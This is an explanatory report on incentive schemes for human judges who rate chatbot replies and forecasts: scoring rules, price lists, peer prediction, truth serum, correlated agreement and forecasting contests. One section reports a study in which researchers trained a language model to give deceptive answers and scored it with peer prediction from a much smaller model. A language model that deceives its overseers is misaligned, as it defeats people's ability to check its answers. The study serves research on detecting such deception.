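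### When explaining the payoffs makes reports worse

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule on a question whose answer participants already had. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer would pick a red urn rather than a blue one, such as 8 in 10, and then asked them for the chance of red. They told all participants that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning the $8 prize. When the true chance of red was 80%, the payoffs were as follows:

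| Stated chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 70% instead of 80% makes winning much more likely if the urn is blue, and lowers the overall chance of winning by only 1 percentage point, worth 8 cents. Danz and colleagues gave groups of about 60 people different amounts of information about these payoffs, and counted any report that differed from the true chance as false.

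| What participants knew | False reports | Reports pulled towards 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs for every possible report | 41.5% | 28.3% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 16.9% |
| A verbal description of how the rule worked | 24.5% | 10.8% |
| Only that accuracy gave the best chance | 21.7% | 5.8% |

The last column covers only questions where the true chance wasn't 50%. Of people with full payoff information, 15% gave the true chance every time, compared with 50% of those who knew only that accuracy was best. One participant with full information stayed near the middle because "you get a 75% chance of getting the $8 anyways". Measured attitudes to risk didn't predict who gave false reports, so risk aversion probably wasn't the cause.

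Another group started without the payoff figures but learned after each round what chance of winning their report had earned. Their false reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two. In a separate test, 162 people chose between the pairs of winning chances without any mention of beliefs, and most failed to choose the best pair. Payoff information also raised false reports under the ordinary quadratic rule, which pays in money, from 25.6% to 39.2%.

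A pull towards 50% matters for a panel with a central threshold because it affects some judges more than others. A judge who believes 0.1 but reports 0.25 will cause the hospital to flag a reply that an honest colleague with the same belief would have let through. The pull can also hide real differences. Danz and colleagues asked people how likely they were to win a contest at adding numbers. Without payoff figures, men rated their chances 15 percentage points higher than women with similar results did. With the figures, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

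### Attempts to replicate the result

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the pull towards the middle, but only by reanalysing the original data, without new participants. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned a new experiment with 140 people at a conference, using the odds in the UK National Lottery, but only eight took part, too few to draw a conclusion.

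Results from larger studies with new participants are more mixed. Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, showed people a jar of 20 marbles, 12 of them red, and asked for the chance of drawing a red one. Under the binarized rule, 96.6% of individuals correctly said 60%, compared with 92.1% of those without payoff information. For a coin toss, fewer people were correct under the rule (84.8%) than without payoff information (93.7%).

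Healy and Kagel also put people in pairs who had to agree on a report, and read their chat messages for signs of deliberate distortion. Under the binarized rule, 8 of 61 pairs at least once submitted a report that differed from a belief they had stated. None of the 31 pairs without payoff information did. Most mistakes on harder questions seemed to come from confusion.

These results don't directly contradict the Pittsburgh experiment. Danz and colleagues found the most false reports when the true chance was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80%, and a report of 60% has little room to move towards the middle. The screens also differed. Participants in Pittsburgh set their answer on a slider with the payoffs directly below it, and Healy and Kagel suspect this design made people less exact and more distracted by the payoffs. So the size of the problem probably depends on how the organisation displays the formula.

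Healy and Kagel also tried a linear rule, under which anyone who saw the 12 red marbles would have done best by reporting 100%. Almost 90% of individuals still said 60%, and only two said 100%. People seem reluctant to lie about a simple fact even when lying pays. But this doesn't show that a linear rule is safe for paid judges, who use it for much longer than participants in an experiment. Healy's notes describe a 1989 study by Nelson and Bessler in which people behaved the same under linear and proper rules at first, but differently in later rounds.

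Paying for accuracy may be unnecessary if people are mostly honest anyway. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021) compared two complex payment rules with a flat fee and found no difference in average accuracy. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) found that the binarized rule led to larger errors than simply asking, and took participants more time and effort. In the 2026 study, however, the researchers supplied the probabilities. A rater has to work out whether a chatbot's answer is faulty, and a flat fee doesn't reward that work.

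### Replacing the formula with a list of choices

Critics of the binarized rule disagree about what should replace it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review experiments in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the most popular payment rules discourage truthful reports. Holt argues for replacing the quadratic rule with a menu of choices, and Healy recommends a type of menu called a multiple price list.

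The list has 100 rows. Row 45, for example, offers a choice between a bet that pays €8 if the reply turns out to be faulty and a lottery with a 45% chance of paying €8. The judge states one number, and a computer draws a row at random. The judge gets the bet if the row is no higher than the stated number, and the lottery otherwise.

Suppose a judge believes the chance of a fault is 30% but says 60%. If the computer draws row 45, the judge gets a bet they believe has a 30% chance of paying out, instead of a lottery with a 45% chance. Honesty is best as long as the judge prefers the option more likely to pay out in each row. Unlike the binarized rule, this method doesn't require the judge to combine the probabilities of several events.

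The list's main weakness is that, when every row is equally likely to be drawn, lying reduces a judge's expected reward by only half as much as under the binarized rule. The organisation can offset this by drawing some rows more often, because honesty remains the best strategy whatever the odds of drawing each row. A hospital with a threshold of 20% could draw most often from the rows between 10% and 30%, which would increase the penalty for small lies near the threshold. It should still sometimes draw the other rows, because otherwise a judge who was 60% confident would have no reason to say 60% rather than 90%.

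The bet on the reply also pays only if the reply has a fault, so judges earn more from faulty replies than from sound ones, even when they report honestly. The organisation should assign items at random and use the list only where judges can't influence the outcome.

Evidence for the list is encouraging but limited. In Healy and Kagel's study, 3 of 61 pairs using the list departed from a belief they had stated, compared with 8 of 61 under the binarized rule. But Banko-Ferran and colleagues found that a closely related method was less accurate than simply asking, though more accurate than the binarized rule. A version called a clock raises the lottery's chance of winning step by step until the participant prefers the lottery to the bet. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* reports that the clock is more accurate than asking for a number when enough participants are naive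 about the method.

### What to tell judges about the formula

Judges need to know that honesty pays, but they don't need to see a payoff beside every possible answer. For a panel paid in chances of a prize, the instruction could read:

"State the chance that this reply contains a fault. Your honest estimate gives you the best chance of winning the prize. The hospital decides which replies to hold and applies the same rule to everyone's estimates. The full payment formula is in the handbook."

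In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy similarly advises researchers to explain the price list in the opening instructions or an optional pop-up, leave it off the decision screen, and have people type a number. The formula should still be available to anyone who wants it, especially when judges depend on the income. Danz and colleagues offered the details on request to the 60 people who hadn't seen the payoffs, and only one asked. The researchers are uneasy about relying on a rule that works best when people don't understand it, but their verbal description produced almost as few false reports as giving no explanation.

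Feedback should tell judges whether the reply was faulty, without showing what each estimate would have earned. In the Pittsburgh experiment, people who learned both which urn the computer had picked and their chance of winning gave more false reports as the rounds went on, but people who learned only the urn did not.

An organisation can test its explanation of the payment rule before relying on it. It could tell judges that a computer will pick one of ten replies at random, two of which are faulty, and ask for the chance that it picks a faulty one. Half the judges would see the planned explanation, and the other half would be told only that honest answers earn more. If more people in the first half answer 30% or 40% instead of 20%, the explanation is distorting their reports and needs to be shorter.

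## Paying judges when the right answer is unknown

Gold items and scoring rules work only if someone can establish the truth about at least some outputs. Nobody can establish whether a reply's tone suits a grieving customer, or whether a plan has a fault that will show only in ten years. An organisation can still pay for good judgement in such cases by comparing judges' reports with each other, but the obvious way to do this gives judges a reason to hide what they see.

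### Paying for a match

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies are faulty. Each judge notices 40% of the faults, independently of the other judges, and never mistakes a sound reply for a faulty one. The organisation pays a judge €1 whenever their report matches a colleague's report on the same reply. If the colleague reports honestly, the judge can expect the following:

| What the judge sees | Chance that the colleague flags | Expected pay for flagging | Expected pay for approving |
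|---|---|---|---|
| A fault | 40% | €0.40 | €0.60 |
| Nothing wrong | 2.5% | €0.025 | €0.975 |

A judge who sees a fault knows that the colleague has probably missed it, so hiding the fault raises the judge's expected pay from 40 to 60 cents. If both judges always hide what they see, each earns €1 on every reply, compared with about €0.95 if both are honest. The organisation then hears about none of the faults, although two honest judges would have caught 64% of them.

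If each judge noticed exactly half of the faults, flagging and approving would pay the same, so the effort of writing a reason would be enough to make a judge prefer approving. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) gives the general condition. Paying for matches supports honesty if, whatever a judge sees, the colleague is more likely to have seen the same thing than any other one thing.

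The scheme penalises whichever report is in the minority, so it doesn't always favour approval. Suppose testers have tried to provoke the chatbot and 90% of its replies are faulty. Each judge recognises 40% of the sound replies and thinks every other reply is faulty. A judge who recognises a sound reply now expects the colleague to flag it 60% of the time, and earns more by flagging it too.

Paying judges for matching a colleague's report can also give them unequal stakes, even under identical contracts. A judge earns more by flagging faults if their colleague notices 80% of them, but by hiding faults if the colleague notices only 20%. Pairing each judge with a new colleague for every reply, drawn at random from the same pool, removes this difference but not the penalty for minority reports.

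### Predicting what a colleague will report

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the same problem in online reviews. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so paying reviewers for agreement would discourage the bad review. The paper's solution, called the peer-prediction method, is to treat each review as a forecast of what another reviewer will report and pay for its accuracy.

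In the chatbot example, it works like this:

1. The judge flags or approves the reply.
2. The organisation works out the chance that a colleague will flag the same reply, given that report. It is 40% after a flag and 2.5% after an approval.
3. The organisation pays the judge for that forecast under a proper scoring rule, using the colleague's actual report as the outcome.

With the quadratic rule and a top payment of €1, the payments are as follows.

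| Judge's report | Colleague flags | Colleague approves | Expected pay after seeing a fault | Expected pay after seeing nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | €0.64 | €0.84 | **€0.76** | €0.84 |
| Approve | €0.05 | €1.00 | €0.62 | **€0.98** |

Honesty now pays 14 cents more than lying in both cases. A judge who flags a fault that the colleague missed still gets 84 cents, because the forecast gave a 60% chance that the colleague would miss it. The organisation does all the calculations, so the judge has to trust that they are right.

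The method works only if judges who see different things expect different reports from their colleagues, which Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. This condition usually holds. The organisation must also know how common faults are and how often judges notice them, and the judges must agree with its figures. Suppose a specialist sees a fault and thinks a colleague has only a 15% chance of noticing and flagging it. That is closer to the 2.5% forecast attached to an approval than to the 40% attached to a flag, so approving pays more. Anyone who thinks colleagues notice fewer than about 21% of faults has a reason to hide the ones they find.

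The method also gives judges little reason to read the replies. A judge who approves everything without looking earns about 96.1 cents per reply, and an honest judge earns 96.7. If checking takes effort worth 10 cents, the top payment has to be about €18 to make checking worthwhile. The organisation could deduct €17 from every payment without changing the incentives, but a judge would then owe about €16 each time a colleague flagged a reply that the judge had approved.

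### Rewarding answers that are more common than people expect

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, introduced, doesn't require the organisation to know any of these rates. Each judge answers two questions: what is your verdict, and what share of the panel will give each verdict? The organisation then gives each verdict an information score,

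ln(actual share of judges who gave it / average share that judges predicted),

where the average is the geometric mean: multiply the *n* predictions together and take the *n*th root. Judges also get a score for the accuracy of their predictions, so they have a reason to take the second question seriously.

Suppose a large panel of honest judges checks one faulty reply. The 40% who notice the fault predict that 40% of the panel will flag the reply, and the others predict 2.5%.

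| Verdict | Actual share | Average prediction | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 40% | 7.6% | +1.66 |
| Approve | 60% | 80.3% | −0.29 |

Flagging is the minority verdict, but it scores higher because more judges flagged the fault than the panel predicted. The score works because people treat their own experience as evidence of other people's. Judges who saw the fault expect many others to have seen it, but those who missed it expect almost nobody to have noticed, which pulls the average prediction below the true share.

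If the reply is sound, everyone approves it and scores about +0.03. In a panel of 1,000, a single judge who flagged it anyway would score about −3.2. A judge who sees nothing wrong thinks there is a 6% chance that the reply has a fault, so expects to score just above zero by approving and about −2.9 by flagging. Both kinds of judge expect to score highest by reporting honestly.

The serum still requires judges to share the same prior beliefs, although the organisation needn't know them, as Witkowski and Parkes explained in 2012. The panel also has to be large enough, and the necessary size depends on those unknown beliefs. In a panel of three, the share who flag a reply can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so it is a poor estimate of how common a verdict would be among judges in general. Few organisations can afford to have hundreds of people check one reply, so the serum suits surveys better than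 everyday review.

### Subtracting agreement that would happen by chance

If two judges each check many replies, the organisation can estimate how often they would agree by chance. Zhang and colleagues trace the idea to a 2013 paper by Dasgupta and Ghosh, and describe a later version called correlated agreement. When there are two possible verdicts, a judge gains a point if their report matches the other judge's report on the same reply, and loses a point if it matches the other judge's report on a different reply.

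In the chatbot example, an honest colleague flags 4% of all replies and approves 96%. The expected scores are therefore:

| What the judge sees | Score for flagging | Score for approving |
|---|---|---|
| A fault | 0.40 − 0.04 = **+0.36** | 0.60 − 0.96 = −0.36 |
| Nothing wrong | 0.025 − 0.04 = −0.015 | 0.975 − 0.96 = **+0.015** |

A judge who approves everything matches the colleague as often on the reply used for the deduction as on the one used for the reward, and so averages zero. The organisation doesn't need to know the fault rate, and judges don't have to predict anything, but replies must be assigned at random from one pool. If one judge's queue contained mostly medical replies and another's mostly jokes, the deduction would no longer measure chance agreement.

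### Shortcuts and errors that judges share

All these methods make honesty a judge's best choice if their colleagues are honest. But they don't guarantee that everyone will start out honest, and judges may settle on some other pattern. The table compares average pay per reply in the chatbot example, counting each point of correlated agreement as €1. In the last column, half the replies are long, and judges flag every long one without reading it.

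| Scheme | All judges are honest | All approve everything | All flag the long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 per match | €0.95 | €1.00 | €1.00 |
| Peer prediction, quadratic rule | €0.97 | €1.00 | €0.82 |
| Correlated agreement | €0.03 | €0 | €0.50 |

Every entry in the last two columns is an equilibrium, because no judge can gain by being the only one to change. Correlated agreement removes the reward for approving everything, but it pays 17 times as much for flagging long replies as for careful checking. Judges always agree about length because it is easy to see, but each of them misses most of the faults. Judges may agree because they found the same fault or because they followed the same habit, and no formula based only on their reports can distinguish the two.

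Judges can fall into such a habit without planning it. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, study a related method for AI outputs, which scores how much information two reports share. They show that an agent can't raise its score by distorting what it knows, but caution that the guarantee can fail if agents add "shared but unhelpful overlap".

An error that all the other judges make is just as hard to correct. Suppose only Ana, one of the three pharmacists, knows that a standard reference book gives an outdated dose. Her colleagues won't flag a reply that repeats it. Under correlated agreement, Ana expects −0.04 for flagging the reply and +0.04 for approving it, which gives the only judge who knows about the error a reason not to report it.

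An organisation can limit both problems by adding a few gold items that judges who use a shortcut would get wrong, such as short faulty replies and long sound ones. It can also let judges send unusual findings to a specialist, and pay for those the specialist confirms. But both remedies require someone to know the truth about some outputs, so it is safest to use peer comparisons alongside these checks.

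### Tests with people

In a 2011 experiment, Shaw, Horton and Chen compared social and financial incentives for workers on an online labour market who analysed the content of written material. Workers did better than chance overall, though results depended heavily on how difficult the question was. The treatments that improved accuracy offered money and asked people to think about how their peers would respond. Most other treatments had weak effects. Workers in India did significantly worse than those in the United States whatever the incentive.

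This test is the closest to ordinary rating work because the researchers measured whether people answered correctly. But the successful treatments combined a payment with a prompt to think about other people's answers, and the prompt alone may make people look more carefully.

Later research on the truth serum has focused on lying. In 2013, Weaver and Prelec reported that people became more truthful when they were told what their answers had earned. In 2017, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues tested the serum on much larger groups in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*. They asked 3,854 people to toss a coin five times in private and paid them 1 cent for every head they reported. They also told about half of them that an algorithm would score their honesty and that the top third would get a 50-cent bonus.

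If everyone had been honest, about 50% of reports would have been tails. Tails made up 43% of reports in the ordinary group and 47% in the truth-serum group, so the serum removed more than half of the shortfall. A second experiment, in which about 3,000 people rolled dice and earned more for higher numbers, also found more honest reports under the serum. Raising the ordinary group's pay to match the serum group's didn't have the same effect.

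It is less clear that the scoring formula caused the improvement. In the coin experiment, people never saw their scores. In the dice experiment, one group saw the score attached to each answer and another knew only that an algorithm was being used, and the two groups' reported rolls didn't differ significantly. Frank and colleagues accept that the mere threat of an algorithm that measures honesty may explain the improvement in the groups that saw no scores. Coins and dice are also an odd test of this formula, because the serum's guarantee depends on people learning about others from their own experience, and people can't learn anything about others' tosses from their own.

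In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements on sensitive subjects such as sexism and ageing. Two groups answered under the truth serum, with bonuses for the top-scoring half, and one of them received part of its bonus midway to build trust. A third group got only the basic payment. The researchers expected the serum to make people more candid, but the two serum groups admitted to fewer unpopular opinions than the basic-payment group, by about a third of a standard deviation. The early bonus made no significant difference.

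The researchers may have misjudged which opinions were unpopular. For example, they assumed that people would be embarrassed to say that younger workers are more productive, but young participants might not be. People also knew that an algorithm would examine their answers, so they may have given the ones they thought the researchers wanted. Either way, telling judges that a formula detects honesty doesn't reliably make them honest, and an earlier preregistered replication also found no benefit. None of these studies followed paid raters long enough to show whether they would learn to exploit the formula.

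### Judges who value money differently

The proofs for the original methods concern a judge's average score. But judges may care about something else, such as reaching a bonus threshold or avoiding a bad week. The best report under a given formula can then depend on what the judge cares about, as it did for the risk-averse judge under the quadratic rule.

Zhang and colleagues use the peer truth serum to illustrate the problem. For each match, this method pays 1 divided by how common the verdict is, so matches on rarer verdicts pay more. In the chatbot example, two matching flags pay €25 and two matching approvals pay about €1.04. Honesty maximises average pay, at about €1.38 per reply. But suppose a judge needs at least €20 from a single reply to reach a bonus. An honest judge gets it only when both judges notice the same fault, which happens on 1.6% of replies. A judge who flags everything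 gets it whenever the colleague flags, on 4% of replies. A judge who wants the bonus should therefore flag everything, while one on the same contract who wants the highest average pay should be honest.

Their remedy is a stricter condition, stochastically dominant truthfulness, which requires that an honest judge be at least as likely to reach any given score as a judge who uses any other strategy. Anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one then does best by being honest, whether they are cautious, like to gamble or need a certain amount of money. This matters for identical stakes because judges offered the same payments can still value the money differently. Under this condition, those differences don't change what they should report.

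Correlated agreement meets the condition for a choice between approving and flagging if the organisation uses each reply in only one comparison. In the chatbot example, an honest judge scores +1 on 5.3% of comparisons and −1 on 2.4%. A judge who approves everything scores +1 less often and −1 more often, each on 3.8% of comparisons. If the organisation reuses replies to save money, the guarantee can fail, because a judge who always gives the same answer can avoid the lowest total.

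Any method that rewards honesty and has bounded scores can meet the condition if the organisation turns the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, as the binarized scoring rule does. Miller and colleagues had already suggested this for risk-averse raters. But luck then hides much of the difference between careful and careless judges. When judges are paid by matches on 100 replies, Zhang and colleagues' formula implies that a single lottery makes the score a tenth as sensitive to effort, relative to its random variation. Holding a separate lottery for each small group of replies recovers some of that sensitivity.

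They also propose a new method, enforced agreement, which avoids lotteries. The organisation decides in advance how many flags should count, such as 4 in every 100 replies. If a judge flags seven, a computer changes three of them, chosen at random, to approvals before it counts matches with the colleague. If a judge flags two, it changes two random approvals to flags. The organisation should apply these changes only to the score and use the judge's real verdicts for its decisions.

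Suppose a judge sees four faults and hides one. On that reply, the chance of matching the colleague's verdict rises from 40% to 60%. But the computer then has to add a fourth flag, and will almost certainly put it on a reply that looked sound, where the chance of a match falls from 97.5% to 2.5%. Hiding the fault therefore lowers the judge's expected number of matches by about 0.75.

In simulations based on real labels, enforced agreement needed the smallest budget to produce a given level of effort. The simulated judges responded exactly as the theory assumes, so the savings are uncertain for real ones. The full guarantee also requires that there be only two possible verdicts, and generally fails if judges can approve, flag or skip. Like the older methods, enforced agreement assumes that the colleague is honest, so it can't stop a whole panel from flagging long replies.

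### Scoring language models against one another

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to score the answers of language models directly. Several models answer the same question. A smaller model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The model whose answer the expert read earns

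ln(probability with that answer) − ln(probability without it).

An answer that helps the expert predict the others therefore scores well. The expert doesn't have to know which answer is right.

The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers. They then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over those with low ones. The expert used in the scoring was about one sixtieth of the model's size. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than asking a model with 7 billion parameters, much larger than the expert, to judge the answers. When the researchers used the scores only to tell honest answers from deceptive ones, peer prediction still worked with models more than 100 times the expert's size. Models that judged answers directly did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

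The method is vulnerable to shared errors, as the chatbot example would suggest. In one test with four copies of a model, deceptive answers outscored honest ones once at least two of the copies were deceptive. The method generally resisted this better when the expert was a much smaller model. The correlation between scores and actual accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

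These experiments show that the scores can carry useful information, but they included no human judges. In most of them, the deceptive models gave false answers because researchers had prompted or trained them to, though one test used a model that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF. Human raters decide how carefully to check a reply based on the pay, the effort and what colleagues will probably do, and they can compare notes in a chat group. The results were weak in the humanities, so the scores may also work poorly for panels that judge tone or offence, where an organisation is least likely to have a known answer.

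### Predicting another panel's forecast

Some questions call for a probability instead of a verdict, such as the chance that an AI system's advice on pensions will leave customers worse off in 20 years. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger and colleagues proposed a method for forecasts that nobody can check soon or ever. The organisation sets up two separate panels and pays each member for predicting the other panel's median forecast. If members believe that the other panel is honest, capable and as well informed as they are, their best prediction is their own estimate of the probability.

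A median varies less than one colleague's verdict, so a judge's pay depends less on which colleagues are chosen. But judges still have a reason to hide anything they know that the other panel doesn't. In the chatbot example, a judge who notices a fault is certain that the reply is faulty, while most members of a large second panel will have noticed nothing and put the chance of a fault at about 6%. The median will then be about 6%, so the judge earns most by predicting 6% too.

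Letting members talk within each panel, but not across panels, can fix this. If the second panel has 11 members who each notice 40% of faults, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one has noticed a given fault and can show it to the rest. The judge should then predict a forecast close to 100%, which is also the honest answer. The organisation still has to choose two panels that don't share blind spots, since neither can be paid for predicting an insight that the other will never have. It can also ask members for their own estimate in a separate, unpaid question. If a member's estimate is far from their paid prediction, they believe the other panel has missed something, and the organisation can ask them what it is.

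## Removing the effects of rankings and prizes

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if judges want a high score for its own sake. If the organisation ranks judges by score and rewards only the top one, each judge needs to beat the others, and exaggerating often helps them do so.

Suppose two judges both believe that a reply has a 60% chance of being faulty, and the one with the higher quadratic score wins a prize. If both report 60%, they tie, and each has a 50% chance of winning. If one reports 61% instead, that judge wins whenever the reply is faulty, which raises their chance of winning to 60% and lowers their expected score by only 0.0001. Reporting 59% would reduce their chance to 40%, because they would win only when the reply is sound.

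The rival then has the same reason to report 62%, and so on. Reporting 100% is always at least as good as any other report, because it wins with probability 0.6 against anything lower and ties with another 100%. The organisation therefore gets two reports of 100% from people who think the reply is only slightly more likely to be faulty than sound.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that forecasters who care about both their score and how they compare with a rival should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. Even a small bonus for beating the rival can cause this. Suppose each judge in the example earns the quadratic score, with a top payment of €1, plus 10 cents for having the higher score. Reporting a slightly higher probability than the rival then pays better than honesty until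 the rival's report reaches about 74%. With a bonus of 80 cents, it pays better until the rival's report is almost 100%.

Real contestants do this deliberately. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a data science competition platform. Landgraf modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

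Distorted reports can still have a useful average. If ten judges each believe an outcome is 60% likely, one equilibrium is for six to report 100% and four to report 0%, which gives each a 10% chance of the prize and keeps the average at 60%. Witkowski and colleagues summarise *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, 2013) as showing that competition can even improve the average when forecasters have both shared and private information. But they point out that more sophisticated ways of combining forecasts usually outperform a simple average, and can take advantage of honest reports. The average also doesn't help an organisation that acts on one judge's report.

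### Leaders play safe and trailers gamble

Rankings also make a judge's stakes depend on their position. Suppose two judges have one reply left to assess, both think it has a 60% chance of being faulty, and the leader is 0.30 points ahead.

| Leader reports | Trailer reports | Trailer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0% |
| 60% | 100% | 0% |
| 60% | 0% | 40% |
| 50% | Anything | 0% |

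If the leader is honest, the trailer can win only by reporting less than about 24%. For example, if the trailer reports 0% and the reply is sound, the trailer scores 1 and the leader scores 0.64, which is enough for the trailer to win. The leader can prevent this by reporting 50%, which guarantees a score of 0.75 and a win. If a hospital relied on the trailer's report of 0%, it would approve a reply that the trailer thinks is probably faulty.

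The two judges have the same contract, skill and beliefs, but the leading judge could lose the prize by making a large error, while the trailing judge loses nothing by making one. Their stakes can also change after every reply, so the organisation can't correct for them with a single adjustment.

### Awarding points by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. They therefore use lotteries:

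1. Each judge states a probability for every item before any answers are known.
2. Once the answers are in, the organisation gives each judge a score between 0 and 1 for each item, for example with the quadratic rule.
3. It holds a separate lottery for each item, with one point as the prize. If there are *n* judges, each one's chance of the point is 1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others).
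4. The judge with the most points wins the contest, and a random draw settles ties.

Here is how one lottery would work for a faulty reply.

| Judge | Stated chance of a fault | Score | Chance of the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 0.99 | 44% |
| Ben | 60% | 0.84 | 36% |
| Chloe | 30% | 0.51 | 20% |

The formula adapts an idea from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004). A judge can't change the others' scores, so they have the best chance of a point if they maximise their own expected score, which means reporting honestly. In the two-judge example, a judge who reports 100% against a rival's 60% now has a 42% chance of the point, compared with 50% for an honest report.

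Dividing each judge's score by the total would be simpler, but it would give judges a reason to misreport their beliefs. The total depends on whether the reply is faulty, so an extra point changes a judge's chance of winning by a different amount in each case. A judge who believes there is a 60% chance that the reply is faulty, and who faces an honest rival, would do best by reporting about 56%.

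The guarantee for the full contest holds only if learning about one item wouldn't change a judge's beliefs about the others. This condition fails if, say, many replies depend on the same reference book. The organisation can avoid this problem by choosing one item at random and giving the whole prize to the winner of that item's lottery. But the best of *n* judges then has at most a 2/*n* chance of winning, or 18% on a panel of 11.

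Lotteries are also much worse than total scores at identifying the best judge. Suppose each of 100 independent items has an 80% chance of a fault, and one judge always reports 80% while the other always reports 60%. If both report honestly, giving the prize to the judge with the higher total score picks the better judge about 99% of the time, while the item-by-item lotteries do so about 66% of the time. The lotteries would need about 3,400 items to reach 99%.

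The gap between lotteries and the highest-score rule widens as the number of judges, *n*, grows. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Frongillo and colleagues showed that the number of items needed grows in proportion to *n* log *n* with lotteries, but only log *n* with the highest-score rule and honest judges. Going from 10 judges to 100 would therefore multiply the number of items needed by about 20 under lotteries and only double it under the highest-score rule. Srinivasan and colleagues know of no major competition that has used the lotteries, and attribute this partly to organisers' dislike of randomness.

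### Whether long contests encourage honesty

Defenders of the highest-score rule argue that exaggeration matters less as a contest gets longer, because luck evens out. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, tested this claim mathematically. They found that two closely matched forecasters will be nearly honest under certain conditions. The proof covers independent yes-or-no events scored by the quadratic rule, and each forecaster must believe that:

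- The total score difference has an absolutely continuous distribution, so that a tie has zero probability.
- On every event, the variance of the score difference is above some fixed positive constant, and its probability density has bounded variation (a smoothness condition).
- σ is greater than 4, where σ is the smallest standard deviation of the total score difference that any choice of reports could produce.
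- For some δ between 0 and 1, honest reporting gives at least a ½ − δ chance of winning, and no other strategy gives more than ½ + δ.
- *P*/σ³ + δ is at most 0.33, where *P* is the largest absolute third moment of the total score difference across possible reports.

Monroe and colleagues explain that the last two conditions roughly require a forecaster to have between a 20% and 80% chance of winning. If all the conditions hold, the largest gap between a forecaster's report and belief on any event shrinks at least as fast as 1/√σ. This upper limit on the gap usually falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of events, so halving it takes 16 times as many events.

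These conditions are hard to meet. If the score difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 per item, σ exceeds 4 only after 400 items. Over that many items, even a slightly better judge will tend to pull ahead, and the contest may no longer be close enough for the result to apply.

A forecaster with a clear lead has a reason to hedge, however long the contest. Monroe and colleagues consider one forecaster who knows that each event has either a 10% or a 90% chance, while the others have no information and believe the chance is 50%. Even with a very large number of events, no equilibrium keeps everyone's reports within about 4 percentage points of their beliefs, measured as a root-mean-square difference.

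The leader gains little by moving reports towards 50%. With 20 events and one rival who always says 50%, the leader has a 99.3% chance of winning with honest reports and a 99.98% chance after moving every report 20 points towards 50%. But the change matters a great deal to a hospital that flags replies at a 20% threshold. If the leader thinks a reply has a 10% chance of a fault, the leader now reports 30%, and the hospital flags it.

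The proof of near-honesty covers only two forecasters. Monroe and colleagues expect the pressure to exaggerate to grow with the number of contestants, because each has to beat all the others. They also conjecture that the highest-score rule will usually pick the best forecaster even when the reports are distorted. The rule may therefore suit an organisation that only wants to find its best judge, but not one that also needs to act on the judges' reports.

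### Scoring against the most accurate peers

WOMAC, short for "wisdom of the most accurate crowd", is meant to reduce the luck that makes exaggeration worthwhile. It compares each forecast with a combined forecast from the other contestants, rather than with what happened. The combined forecast gives more weight to the contestants who did best against actual outcomes. In the preferred version, it is a simple average of the top few per cent.

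Suppose an event had a 5% chance of happening, and it happened. The best peers had put the chance at 4%.

| Forecaster | Report | Squared error against the outcome | Squared error against the best peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 6% | 0.88 | 0.0004 |
| Weak | 30% | 0.49 | 0.07 |

Ordinary scoring favours the weak forecaster, who was further from the true probability but luckier. WOMAC favours the strong one.

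Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of past forecasts. One came from 1,683 people who answered all 50 questions in a 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten. The other came from 304 active participants in a US government research programme who answered at least half of 58 questions. The researchers scored people on random sets of 5 to 40 questions, drawing 150 sets of each size, and checked how well those scores predicted accuracy on ten other questions. WOMAC scores predicted accuracy better than ordinary scores in both datasets, though the advantage was smaller in the second. Averaging about the top 5% of peers came closest to the actual outcomes, but other cut-offs worked almost as well.

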